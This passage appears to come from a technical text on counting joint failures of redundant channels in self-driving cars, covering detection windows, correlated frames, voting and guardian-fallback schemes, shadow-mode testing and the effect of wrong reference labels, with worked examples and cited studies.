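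Suppose that three channels detect the vehicle at 40, 20 and 10 metres. The middle distance, 20 metres, is 3.6 metres less than the car needs to stop, and the collision speed is about 7 m/s. The collision speed would be the same if the third channel had missed the vehicle completely. With a pass mark of 23.6 metres, two channels fail in both cases. Two would also fail if the second channel had detected the vehicle at 8 metres and the third had missed it, but the collision speed would then be nearly 15 m/s.

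A tester who needs a yes-or-no count can set the pass mark at the stopping distance, as long as the mark changes with speed. Recording the detection distance itself is better, because the tester can then apply any pass mark later. In BMW's simulation, higher speeds lengthened braking distances and also shortened detection distances, because the car travels further during the filter's delay. BMW kept the filter to limit false braking, and instead limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

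### Consecutive frames are not separate trials

A camera that misses a vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the next, a tenth of a second later, because the light, angle and background have hardly changed. Thirty frames of one vehicle therefore provide much less evidence than one frame each of thirty vehicles. If the outcomes of the thirty frames correlate at 0.9, they are worth about 1.1 independent frames, by the formula for the effective number of independent estimators, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

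In the 500-hour test, both cameras missed the same 4 of 1,000 vehicles, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.11% to 1.0% for the joint miss rate. A tester who treats the same data as 120 joint misses in 30,000 independent frames gets an interval of 0.33% to 0.48%. The estimate is 0.4% either way, but the second interval is about a sixth as wide.

Counting frames instead of encounters is a worse mistake when a channel has no failures. For 1,000 encounters without a miss, BMW's formula for failures per demand gives 1 in 1,002. If the tester enters 30,000 frames instead and treats the result as a failure probability per encounter, that probability is about 30 times too low. A 2oo3 calculation that multiplies two such probabilities gives a result about 900 times too low.

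Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, list several reasons why failures of real-time control software come in runs. A first failure may leave wrong values in the program's memory, or it may be a sign that the computer is overloaded. Inputs such as temperature and position also change gradually, and inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together, so a failure on one cycle is likely to be followed by a failure on the next.

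Runs matter because many controlled systems can ride out a brief error. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues, in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, argue that system failure must therefore be defined over successive cycles. Suppose that a control program runs ten times a second and is wrong in one cycle in a million. Butler and Finelli convert such a rate to a probability of failure over a longer period with 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of cycles, here 36,000 for one hour. This treats the cycles as independent. If the errors instead come in runs of 30, the probability of harm within an hour changes as follows:

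| What causes harm | Independent errors | Errors in runs of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong cycle | 3.5% | 0.12% |
| Ten wrong cycles in a row | Practically zero | 0.12% |

Assuming independence overstates the risk thirtyfold in the first row and misses it completely in the second. The average error rate is the same throughout, so a tester can't use it to determine which case applies. In a 1oo2 design, the relevant runs are those in which neither channel gives a correct output.

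*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar result from simulations of a car that intermittently failed to detect the vehicle it was following. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

Strigini and Littlewood recommend choosing a stretch of operation long enough that results in one stretch are nearly independent of results in the next, such as a whole mission phase. Where that isn't practical, they suggest counting each burst of failures as one event. For a spacecraft that can survive a short burst, the tester also needs to record how long the bursts last. In driving, the natural stretch is the encounter, although encounters may also be related. Ten red lights on one street at sunset share the same low sun, so they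 are not ten fully independent trials.

### How long the window should be

The window for a joint failure is the time in which a correct output from either channel would still prevent the harm. It opens when a response to the danger is first needed and closes at the last moment when an output leaves enough time for the adjudicator, the brakes and the car to act. Two channels in a 1oo2 design fail together if neither gives a correct output within the window, even if their individual errors never overlap. In a design that needs two outputs, the second must arrive before the window closes.

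In the 30-frame example, the window covers frames 1 to 20. At 10 m/s, the car would need only 12.1 metres to stop and the window would extend to frame 41. If the channels missed the same frames as before and none after frame 24, A would report at frame 27 and B at frame 39, both in time. The tester should therefore calculate the window for each encounter from the car's speed and distance.

For a continuous function, the window is the longest time the system can safely go without a correct output. A car that drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s with 0.6 metres to spare leaves its lane after two seconds. If it needs half a second to correct its course, it can tolerate 1.5 seconds without a lane estimate. Two redundant lane estimators therefore fail jointly only if both are out at the same time for longer than 1.5 seconds.

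## Trajectories and control commands

A car's learned controller can output a trajectory, a planned series of positions over the next few seconds, or a command such as a steering angle or braking rate. Two trajectories almost never match exactly, and many situations allow several safe ones. A tester therefore can't find identical wrong outputs by checking whether two outputs match each other and differ from a single right answer.

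Suppose a van has stopped in the middle of a wide one-way street, with a wall on the left and parked motorcycles on the right. The car and the van are each 2 metres wide. The car gets through if its centre passes between 2 and 3.5 metres to either side of the van's centre. It hits the van if it passes closer, and the wall or the motorcycles if it passes further out. It can also stop behind the van.

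Channel A plans to pass the van 2.8 metres to the left, and channel B plans to pass it 2.8 metres to the right. Both plans are safe, but their average leads straight into the van. Taking the middle of three values can fail too. If channel C plans to pass 0.2 metres to the right, C's plan is the middle one and the car hits the van. One wrong channel then defeats a three-channel design, whereas a 2oo3 vote on a yes-or-no question would tolerate one wrong channel.

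Two controllers can also issue different commands without either being wrong. A car approaching the van at 15 m/s from 60 metres away can brake immediately at 2 m/s² and stop after 56 metres, or wait and brake at 7 m/s², which takes 16 metres. At the start, a controller using the first approach commands braking and one using the second doesn't, yet both stop the car in time.

### Correct programs that disagree

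The problem is older than learned controllers. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that rounding can lead correct program versions to completely different outputs, even on a task that seems to have only one correct solution. Suppose two versions swerve if an obstacle is less than 30 metres away and brake otherwise. If one calculates 29.9999 metres and the other 30.0001, the first swerves and the second brakes. A voter could then fail to find a consensus although neither version has failed. Allowing a tolerance around 30 metres only moves the problem to the edge of the tolerance.

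Pullum (1993), in *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, uses the broader term "multiple correct results". Such results can come from rounding, from comparisons like the one above, or from tasks that have several solutions. Pullum developed an adjudicator for tasks of this last kind, and described the lack of ways to handle multiple correct results as one factor limiting the practical use of N-version programming.

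In driving, people may also disagree about which plans are correct. Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, points out that two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead but may disagree on whether to yield at an intersection. A tester who wants to count joint failures of planners must therefore first decide what makes a plan wrong.

### Three ways to count joint failures

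One way to define coincident failure for two plans is to count shared deviations, where both stray from a reference trajectory by more than a tolerance. Another is to count shared violations, where both plans break a safety condition, such as keeping clear of every object. The narrowest definition counts only shared conflicts, where both plans would hit the same object.

For the van, let the reference be a human driver's path 2.8 metres to the left, with a tolerance of 1 metre:

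| Plan A | Plan B | Shared deviation | Shared violation | Shared conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 2.8 m to the right | Stops behind the van | Yes | No | No |
| 1.9 m to the left, hits the van | 3.6 m to the left, hits the wall | No | Yes | No |
| 1.9 m to the left, hits the van | 1.9 m to the left, hits the van | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 m to the left, hits the van | 1.5 m to the right, hits the van | Yes | Yes | Yes |
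| 0.5 m to the right, hits the van | 4 m to the left, hits the wall | Yes | Yes | No |

Counting deviations wrongly includes two safe plans in the top row and wrongly leaves out four collisions in the next two rows. A tolerance of 0.5 metres would catch those collisions, but it would also reject a safe plan that passes 2.1 metres to the left.

Counting deviations from the driver's path as errors can produce a perfect correlation between channels that never fail. Suppose drivers pass a van on either side equally often and both channels always pass on the left. Both channels then deviate whenever the driver went right, so their error correlation is 1, although every plan is safe. Counting deviations makes more sense where only one path is acceptable, as in a narrow lane.

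Small deviations can matter. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) examined 69 simulated scenes in which a camera-based planner drove off the road. In 43 of them, the car was within 0.7 metres of the human driver's path when it first left the road, and in 11 of those it was on that path. With a tolerance of 1 metre, none of the 43 would count as a deviation at that moment.

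Counting violations suits a system that can switch to whichever plan is safe, because it lacks a safe option only when both plans are unsafe. However, the result depends on the safety condition. If the car must keep half a metre from every object, two plans that pass the van at 2.2 metres on either side are no longer safe and count as a joint failure. Mobileye notes that a car could reduce risk on a residential road by crawling past every parked vehicle, but it would block traffic. Someone has to decide how much risk is reasonable, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, want companies to be open about that decision.

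A shared conflict is the closest counterpart to an identical wrong output, even though the two plans may be mirror images, as in the fourth row. It matters most when the channels check each other's plans. If A's plan hits the van and B's hits the wall, A may have detected the wall and B the van, in which case each can reject the other's plan and the car can stop. If both plans hit the van, both channels may have missed it, and then neither would reject the other's plan. A shared conflict doesn't prove that both missed the van, though, because B may have detected it and planned to pass too close.

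### Failed routes and infractions

Even for a single channel, the number of failures can change a lot with the definition of failure. In *TrajWAM*, Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model on the 220 simulated routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark. The car failed to reach its destination on 30 routes. On another 24, it arrived but committed a disqualifying infraction, such as hitting a vehicle or leaving the prescribed route. It therefore failed on 54 routes by the benchmark's strict definition, and on 13 of those it collided with another vehicle.

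Suppose that a second, independent channel failed equally often. The following table gives the number of routes on which both would fail by chance, and the highest dependence ratio the pair could have:

| What counts as a failure | Failed routes | Both fail by chance | Highest possible dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reaching the destination | 30 (13.6%) | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Not reaching it, or a disqualifying infraction | 54 (24.5%) | 13.3 | 4.1 |
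| Collision with another vehicle | 13 (5.9%) | 0.8 | 17 |

Including infractions less than doubles the number of failures for one channel but more than triples the number of joint failures expected by chance. Counting only unfinished routes would miss 8 of the 13 collision routes, because the car still reached its destination on those 8. It would also count as failures 12 timeouts and 5 routes where the car was blocked, which may be harmless.

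An overall success rate can also hide the failures that matter most for a given hazard. TrajWAM succeeded on 75% of all routes, compared with 71% for an earlier model, DeepSight. On the routes that tested emergency braking, TrajWAM succeeded on only 65%, compared with 78% for DeepSight.

### Measures of unsafe plans

A test can also evaluate plans without driving the route. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inserts hazards such as pedestrians and collapsed road surfaces into real driving images. The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. The human driver's recorded path may run through the new hazard, so it is no longer a valid reference. Slowing, stopping, yielding or driving around the hazard may all be acceptable.

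Luo and colleagues use four measures. The unsafe rate is the share of plans that enter the hazard region. The clearance score gives such a plan 0, and otherwise gives the closest distance to the hazard divided by the required distance, up to a maximum of 1. The proximity score is highest when the plan keeps exactly the required distance d(safe). For a plan that stays out of the region and comes no closer than a distance d, it is

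d(safe) / (|d − d(safe)| + d(safe))

The trajectory shift is the average distance between the planner's paths with and without the hazard.

If the required distance is 1 metre, a plan that passes at 0.5 metres gets a clearance score of 0.5 and a proximity score of 0.67. One that passes at 3 metres gets a clearance score of 1 but a proximity score of 0.33. If a tester treated proximity scores below 0.5 as failures, two planners that kept 3 metres away would count as failing together. Luo and colleagues use the proximity score only to diagnose whether a planner avoids hazards by more or less than it needs to.

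Results for five of the seven planners they tested show how far the measures diverge. Dividing the average clearance score by the share of plans that stay out of the hazard region gives the last column:

| Planner | Unsafe rate | Trajectory shift | Average clearance score | Clearance score of plans that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 1.57 m | 21.0% | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 2.20 m | 19.6% | 93% |
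| VAD | 80.3% | 1.68 m | 13.9% | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 1.97 m | 10.4% | 57% |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 1.25 m | 4.9% | 62% |

AutoVLA changed its plans more than ST-P3 did when a hazard appeared, but entered the hazard region more often. VAD entered the region only slightly more often than ST-P3, but when it stayed out, it kept much less of the required distance. Counting insufficient clearance as a failure would therefore give VAD more failures than the unsafe rate indicates.

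The high unsafe rates also limit what the benchmark can show about dependence. Given their individual unsafe rates, ST-P3 and Impromptu VLA must both be unsafe in between 57% and 78% of scenes, and independence would give 62%. Their dependence ratio must therefore be between 0.93 and 1.27, but their error correlation could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.98. A ratio near 1 would thus be weak evidence of how similarly they fail.

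These rates describe plans rather than crashes, because a planner that initially heads for a hazard might correct itself when it replans half a second later. Luo and colleagues say their test covers local responses to a hazard and does not establish whether a car that acts on the planner's plans would be safe.

### The Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme

A redundant system has to choose one plan, and a majority vote may not be able to. If one channel wants to turn left, another right and the third to go straight, no majority exists. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, propose a scheme with three different roles:

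1. The primary plans a trajectory or predicts where the lane is.
2. The guardian makes no plan of its own. It judges whether the primary's output is valid.
3. If the guardian accepts the output, the car follows the primary.
4. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows the fallback, which has made its own plan.

The primary can pass the van on the left while the fallback would pass it on the right, because the scheme never compares their plans. Mobileye notes that for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake, the scheme is equivalent to a two-out-of-three vote. Suppose the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, they form a majority. If they disagree, the lidar must agree with one of them.

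To find what defeats the scheme, follow the rule from the primary's plan onwards. If the plan is unsafe and the guardian accepts it, the car follows it. If the guardian rightly rejects it, the car is in danger only if the fallback is also unsafe. If the primary's plan is safe and the guardian accepts it, nothing goes wrong. But if the guardian wrongly rejects a safe plan, an unsafe fallback takes over. In an example with 10,000 encounters, this could look as follows:

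| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Wrongly accepts | Not used | 5 |
| Unsafe | Rightly rejects | Unsafe | 10 |
| Safe | Wrongly rejects | Unsafe | 6 |

The system fails in 21 encounters, and in each of them at least two components are wrong. Adding the probabilities of the three rows gives

P(failure) = P(PG) + P(PF) + P(GF) − 2P(PGF)

Here P(PG) is the probability that the primary and the guardian are both wrong, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The formula is the same as for a 2oo3 vote, but the guardian is wrong when it accepts an unsafe plan or rejects a safe one. If each component is wrong with probability ε and their errors are independent, the formula gives 3ε² − 2ε³. This agrees with Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's theorem that the failure probability is of order ε².

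The theorem depends on errors being independent. The approximation by Gottschalk and colleagues implies that even a small correlation between errors can make the failure rate many times higher when ε is small.

Comparing the two planners alone would also give the wrong number of failures. Suppose the fallback's plan was also unsafe in 2 of the 5 encounters in the top row. Both planners then have unsafe plans in 12 encounters, but the system fails in 21. In the other 9, one plan was safe, but the guardian chose the unsafe one.

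A stricter guardian can increase the total number of failures. Suppose the primary is unsafe in 100 of the 10,000 encounters, and the guardian rejects 95 of these unsafe plans along with 300 safe ones. The fallback is unsafe in 2% of the encounters where the guardian rejects a safe plan, which gives the 6 failures in the table. If a stricter setting rejects 99 unsafe plans and 1,000 safe ones, and the 2% rate still applies, unnecessary switches to the fallback cause 20 failures. The total rises from 21 to at least 31, even though the guardian misses only one unsafe plan instead of five.

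A tester needs to know how often the fallback is unsafe after correct rejections (10 of 95, or 11%, in the example) and after wrong ones (2%). Its average error rate is not enough, as with the fallback classifier in a cascade.

TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar design by Kopetz, with primary, monitoring and fallback systems and a separate decision system. The calculations above assume that whatever carries out the switch always works. If it can fail, a single fault in it could defeat the whole design.

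### The Safety Shell

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different arrangement, in which every channel can drive the car and helps to check the others. Each channel has a planner and a world model, which represents the road and predicts how other road users will move. The Safety Shell tests every plan against every world model. It estimates the probability and severity of events such as collisions at each future moment, and treats a plan as dangerous if the risk exceeds a threshold in any world model.

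It then chooses a plan by three rules. It selects the most preferred channel if safety and comfort allow. If the current channel's plan leads into danger, it switches to a safe channel that is sufficiently preferred. If danger is immediate and no channel has a safe plan, it starts an emergency manoeuvre.

The Safety Shell can delay switching after a warning. It calculates the last moment at which the emergency manoeuvre would still avoid the danger, and until then it can wait for the current channel to correct its plan or for a false alarm to disappear. A dangerous plan therefore counts as a system failure only if the response comes too late, so counting failures requires a time window.

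If channel A's plan would hit the van and channel B's would hit the wall, a Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme with A as the primary and B as the fallback leads to a crash whether or not the guardian accepts A's plan. The Safety Shell can reject both plans because B's world model contains the van and A's contains the wall. The car then starts the emergency manoeuvre. The design therefore tolerates two unsafe plans as long as at least one world model reveals each danger and the emergency manoeuvre works.

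If the van is missing from both world models, however, neither channel can reject a plan that hits it. In a two-channel Safety Shell, B uses the same world model to make its own plan and to check A's, so one missed object can compromise both. A guardian with its own sensors could still reject the plan, but an unsafe fallback would then take over.

As with channels in a 1oo3 design, adding world models reduces misses but increases false alarms. A false obstacle in one world model does not always stop the car, because that channel may plan a path around it that the other world models also accept. If no such path exists, the car makes an emergency manoeuvre, which may itself be dangerous. Hanselaar and colleagues note that a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state.

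The channels must also differ in how they work. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of test drives that attributed only 14% of disengagements to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies, which are built-in limits of a function that particular circumstances expose. Two identical channels share these limits and will tend to make the same mistake. Different channels can disagree, but neither measures the truth directly, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

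### Two decoders on one backbone

Two planners can share components even when their outputs differ. In GuardLTF, which Shu and colleagues built, two trajectory decoders share a backbone, the part of the network that turns camera images into internal features. The second decoder is a copy of the first, trained further to keep the car away from the road edge. The system also predicts a map of the road from the same backbone and uses it to check plans.

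In test scenes where the second decoder made at least half of the plans, the car left the road 42 times, compared with 101 times without it. The typical sideways shift was 0.11 metres. A tester with a tolerance of 1 metre would treat two such paths as the same output, although one stays on the road and the other doesn't.

The map check was less effective. It intervened in only 27 of 113 scenes where the car still left the road. The predicted map usually didn't show the road edge that the car crossed. This resembles a guardian accepting an unsafe plan from the primary, and the two share a backbone. But these 113 scenes exclude any exits that the check prevented, so they can't be used to estimate how often it accepts unsafe plans overall.

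Other errors could affect both decoders and the check at once. If glare removes a parked car from the backbone's features, neither decoder has the information it needs to avoid the car, and the predicted map is unlikely to show it. The map also doesn't include cyclists, so no check based on it can reject a plan because of a cyclist.

GuardLTF's normal operation provides little evidence of how often both decoders would fail, because the system usually chooses one before either has run, and only that one produces a plan. Shu and colleagues did run the original planner and the complete GuardLTF system on the same 3,625 scenes. The original planner had an at-fault collision or left the road in 103 scenes, and GuardLTF did so in 45. Given only these totals, the two could share anywhere from 0 to 45 failures, compared with about 1.3 expected by chance. A tester would have to match the results scene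 by scene to find the actual number.

### Failures that never happen

Two classifiers can label the same image without changing it, but only one controller can drive a car at a time. The controller in charge determines where the car will be a second later, what its cameras record and how other drivers respond. The other controller's failure is counterfactual, meaning it would have happened only if that controller had been in charge.

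This leaves two questions: whether channel B would have failed if it had driven from the start, and whether it would fail after taking over from A. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards the van and needs 23.6 metres to stop. Driving alone, B would have started braking 40 metres away and stopped safely. But A is driving and does not brake, and B takes over at 20 metres. If B can only brake, the car hits the van at about 7 m/s.

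To answer both questions, a tester can save a starting state in a simulator, including the positions and speeds of all road users and the contents of each controller's memory. The tester lets A drive from that state, resets the simulator and lets B drive from the same state. In a third run, A drives until the guardian rejects its plan and B then takes over. Results for 1,000 starting states might look like this:

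| Run | Failures |
|---|---|
| A drives throughout | 40 |
| B drives throughout | 30 |
| Starting states in which both of these runs fail | 6 |
| A drives until the guardian rejects its plan, then B | 15 |

Suppose the guardian rejects A's plan in all 40 of A's failures and in no other run. If the 15 include the 6 shared failures, B would have coped with the other 9 on its own but took over too late or in too difficult a position. A tester comparing independent controllers would use the count of 6, while a designer who wants B as a fallback needs the count of 15.

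Replay gives a fair comparison only if the simulator behaves the same way in both runs. When Shu and colleagues repeated 1,198 scenes, they got the same result every time, so differences between their paired runs came from the controllers. In a simulator with random traffic, one run of each controller isn't enough, because both might fail in a scene by chance. The tester should repeat each pair of runs with several random seeds.

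Repeatable results can still be unrealistic. In GuardLTF's simulator, some vehicles follow recorded paths and don't react to the car. When GuardLTF kept the car stationary at the start of a scene, a following vehicle ran into it in 76 scenes, though many real drivers would have braked. Letting the car creep forward on a clear road reduced the number of these collisions to 39. If two controllers both wait in such a scene, the tester could count two failures that the simulator caused.

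The controller also drove for only 5 seconds in each simulated scene. A car drifting at 0.1 m/s towards a wall 0.6 metres away would reach it after 6 seconds, so neither controller would fail in the test, even if both drifted the same way.

Companies can also collect outputs on real roads by running a second controller in shadow mode, where it receives the car's sensor data and plans trajectories but doesn't drive. The tester can compare these trajectories with recorded objects, count how often a guardian would reject them, and check whether both controllers' planned trajectories would have hit the same stationary van. This evidence is useful, but it covers only situations that the active controller or the driver created.

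In shadow mode, the drifting controller looks almost harmless. If it makes a new plan every half second, each plan starts from where the active controller has put the car, so the drift reaches only 5 centimetres and never builds up to a collision in the log. Shadow mode can also make a controller look more dangerous than it is, because a plan that leads into the van might have changed half a second later, once the controller had seen the van from its own path.

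TrajWAM's training data has the same gap. Fang and colleagues explain that driving records show what followed the path the car took, but not what would have followed other paths. During training, they compare the predicted future for the actual path with what happened. For an altered path, they don't know the right prediction, so they can only require that the prediction change. A shadow log likewise has no outcome for a plan to cut in front of another car, because the other driver never had to respond to it.

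The log is least informative when the active controller fails. If a safety driver takes over just before the car reaches the van, the tester can't tell from the log whether the active controller would have recovered or what the shadow controller would have done if it had been driving. To find out, the tester has to reconstruct the moment before the takeover in a simulator and run each controller from there.

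## One test log scored under several definitions

Unlike controllers, classifiers can be tested on recordings alone, so a tester can score one log under several definitions of joint failure. The log below is invented and uses new numbers for the car's two cameras.

The car meets 10,000 traffic lights. For each encounter, the log holds the last label each channel gave before the car had to start braking. The label can be red, amber, green or none. "None" is the right answer when the only lights in view apply to other lanes. The car must stop for red and amber, which occur in 2,500 encounters, and may drive on in the other 7,500.

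| Right response | Error | Channel A | Channel B | Both | Both, same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Reports green or none | 40 | 30 | 18 | 11 |
| Stop | Confuses red and amber | 110 | 90 | 12 | 12 |
| Stop | One channel makes each of these errors | | | 10 | 0 |
| Drive on | Reports red or amber | 150 | 100 | 40 | 16 |
| Drive on | Confuses green and none | 100 | 80 | 6 | 6 |
| Drive on | One channel makes each of these errors | | | 34 | 0 |
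| **Total** | | **400** | **300** | **120** | **45** |

The harm is a collision after the car runs a stop signal, so only the errors in the top row are hazardous. An unneeded stop counts as benign here.

### Four shared fractions

Dividing the joint failures by the average number of failures per channel gives a different shared fraction for each definition:

| Joint failure | Average failures per channel | Joint failures | Shared fraction |
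|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous error | 350 | 120 | 0.34 |
| Identical wrong label | 350 | 45 | 0.13 |
| Joint hazardous error | 35 | 18 | 0.51 |
| Identical hazardous error | 35 | 11 | 0.31 |

All four fractions are correct for the events they describe, although the largest is four times the smallest. Requiring matching labels lowers the fraction because it removes joint failures but leaves each channel's own failures in the denominator. Counting only hazardous errors raises the fraction because the average number of failures falls by a factor of 10, while the number of joint failures falls by a factor of less than 7.

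The score also depends on the denominator. Tunctürk and colleagues divide the shared failures by the strongest agent's failures rather than by the average, which changes the 0.51 for joint hazardous errors to 18 / 30 = 0.60.

The dependence ratio for simultaneous errors is 10. For hazardous errors, it depends on which encounters the tester includes:

stop encounters only: (18 / 2,500) / (40 / 2,500 × 30 / 2,500) = 37.5

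all encounters: (18 / 10,000) / (40 / 10,000 × 30 / 10,000) = 150

The second ratio is four times the first because only a quarter of the encounters require a stop. The shared fraction is 0.51 either way, since the number of encounters cancels out.

### What the log predicts for each design

A 1oo2 car stops if either channel reports red or amber, so it runs the 18 stop signals that both channels miss. A comparator that stops the car whenever the labels differ runs only 11 of them, because in the other 7 cases one channel reports green and the other reports none.

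The comparator triggers its fallback on 535 of the 10,000 encounters. In 460 of these, only one channel is wrong, and in the other 75, both are wrong but report different labels. The car had to stop anyway at 207 of the 535, and the other 328 stops are unneeded. Another 16 unneeded stops occur where both channels report the same false red or amber.

| Design | Missed stops in 2,500 | Unneeded stops in 7,500 |
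|---|---|---|
| Channel A alone | 40 | 150 |
| Channel B alone | 30 | 100 |
| 1oo2 | 18 | 210 |
| 2oo2 | 52 | 40 |
| Comparator over labels | 11 | 344 |

Replacing 1oo2 with the comparator would prevent 7 missed stops but cause 134 more unneeded ones. If the 2,500 cases are a random sample, 18 misses are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 1.1%, and 11 misses with a rate of about 0.2% to 0.8%. These ranges overlap, but the comparator can't do worse than 1oo2 at stop signals, because it misses only some of the signals that 1oo2 misses.

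Overlap again hurts 1oo2 and helps 2oo2. If the channels missed stop signals independently, 1oo2 would miss about 0.5 in 2,500 and 2oo2 about 70.

The 120 simultaneous errors matter for a system that must name the exact label and has some way of picking the better channel, since it still fails when both labels are wrong. They aren't the number of missed stops for any of these designs. The 45 identical errors are the wrong labels that a comparator passes on, but only 11 of them send the car through a stop signal. Reporting all 45 as missed stops would overstate the comparator's total about fourfold.

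### Errors from using the wrong figure

Mistakes are harder to spot when a designer takes a dependence figure from one test and combines it with miss rates from another. Suppose that the designer of the 1oo2 car knows that the channels miss 40 and 30 of 2,500 stop signals, but not how many both miss. Multiplying a shared fraction by the average of 35, or a dependence ratio by the 0.48 joint misses expected by chance, gives these predictions:

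| Figure used | Predicted joint misses |
|---|---|
| Shared fraction for identical wrong labels (0.13) | 4.5 |
| Dependence ratio for simultaneous errors (10) | 4.8 |
| Shared fraction for identical hazardous errors (0.31) | 11 |
| Shared fraction for simultaneous errors (0.34) | 12 |
| Shared fraction for joint hazardous errors (0.51) | 18 |
| Hazardous dependence ratio over stop encounters (37.5) | 18 |
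| Hazardous dependence ratio over all encounters (150) | 72 |

The prediction of 72 is easy to reject because channel B misses only 30 stop signals, so both channels can't miss more than 30. The low predictions are more dangerous because they look plausible. A designer who used the shared fraction for identical wrong labels would expect only a quarter of the actual missed stops.

The opposite mismatch, combining a ratio for stop encounters with miss rates for all encounters, is just as easy to overlook. The miss rates are then 0.4% and 0.3%, and multiplying their product by 37.5 predicts 4.5 joint misses in 10,000 encounters, but the log has 18.

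### Thirty wrong reference answers

So far, this section has treated the reference labels as correct. Suppose a reviewer watches the recordings again and finds 30 encounters where the reference label is wrong and both channels were right. The log counted all 30 as identical wrong labels, because both channels gave the same label and it differed from the reference.

| | Before the review | After the review |
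|---|---|---|
| Channel A wrong | 400 | 370 |
| Channel B wrong | 300 | 270 |
| Both wrong | 120 | 90 |
| Both wrong, same label | 45 | 15 |
| Shared fraction, simultaneous errors | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Shared fraction, identical wrong labels | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Only 0.3% of the reference labels were wrong, but they accounted for two thirds of the identical errors. Correcting them lowers the matching rate from 38% to 17%. If errors were spread evenly over the three possible wrong labels, the rate would be 33%, so the channels seemed slightly more likely than chance to give the same wrong label before the review and now seem less likely to.

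The change in missed stops depends on which labels were wrong. The 30 wrong labels could include all 11 identical hazardous errors or none of them, so after the review the 1oo2 design could have 7 to 18 missed stops and the comparator 0 to 11. The 535 fallbacks stay the same because counting disagreements doesn't require a reference answer.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of how well language models judge the running time and memory use of programs, explains why errors in reference labels matter less for ranking models. A faulty label "is wrong for every model at once", so much of its effect cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The effect doesn't cancel in a count of joint failures, because a faulty label can make several channels appear to fail together.

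As with matching rates on multiple-choice tests, the distortion from wrong reference labels grows as the channels improve. Suppose two channels each err on 10 of 10,000 encounters, never on the same one, and the reference labels are wrong on 10 other encounters. Each channel then appears to err 20 times, and both appear to err together 10 times. The dependence ratio is 250 and the shared fraction is 0.5, although the channels have no errors in common.

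Error rates of this size are realistic. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, uses a program that determines a traffic light's colour from its bright pixels. The program agreed with human labels on 97.81% of 11,318 lights, and yellow was the main source of error. At that rate, 219 of 10,000 labels would be wrong, almost twice the 120 joint errors in the log. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, describes traffic-light datasets in which some lights are unlabelled and the label for the same light changes from one image to the next. When the reference label changes wrongly between frames, a tester who counts by frame would record a joint error even though both channels were correct.

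### Errors that a review of failures can't find

Reference errors can also hide joint failures. If the light is red but the reference answer is green, two channels that report green are both scored as correct. This can easily happen when the channels and the reference share a source of information.

*Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) reports 20 wrong labels in Lyft's driving dataset, which records which traffic light applies to each lane. One label assigned a left-turn lane to the light for traffic going straight. A car that relied on it could turn left on red. If both channels and the annotator used that map, all three would read the wrong light, and the log would record both channels as correct.

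Reviewing the 45 identical wrong labels finds all 30 reference errors in the example with little work, but it can't find a hidden miss. To find one, the reviewer has to look among the 7,290 encounters where the reference answer and both channels agree that the car may drive on. If a random sample of 1,000 of these contained no hidden misses, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be about 0.3%, or about 22 encounters, which is more than the 18 joint misses the log already contains. A recording of the signal's state would be better evidence than a second look at the images, provided it comes from the right signal.

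Reviewing only apparent failures can only make the channels look better, so reviewers should report how many agreements and how many failures they checked.

### Physics problems with wrong solutions

Correcting the reference has changed results in real tests. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, at first seemed to have failed several of them. The physicists who wrote the problems then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. In each of these cases, the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

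No agent solved the remaining problem. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on that problem and three others, so it shares one failure with Astra. If three of the original solutions had stayed wrong and both models had answered those problems correctly, Astra would appear to fail on 4 problems, Opus on 7 and both on 4. Their shared fraction would rise from 0.40 to 0.73.

A larger review shows how common such cases can be. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine 308 cases from six physics tests in which a model seemed to be wrong. They sorted the cases by cause:

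| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference solution | 194 | 63% |
| Right answer that the grader rejected | 95 | 31% |
| Actual error by the model | 19 | 6% |

In one case, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution wrote the same value as √6P/18. For four of the tests, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so the 6% doesn't apply to failures in general. It does show that joint failures on hard questions need checking for grading errors before they are attributed to the models.

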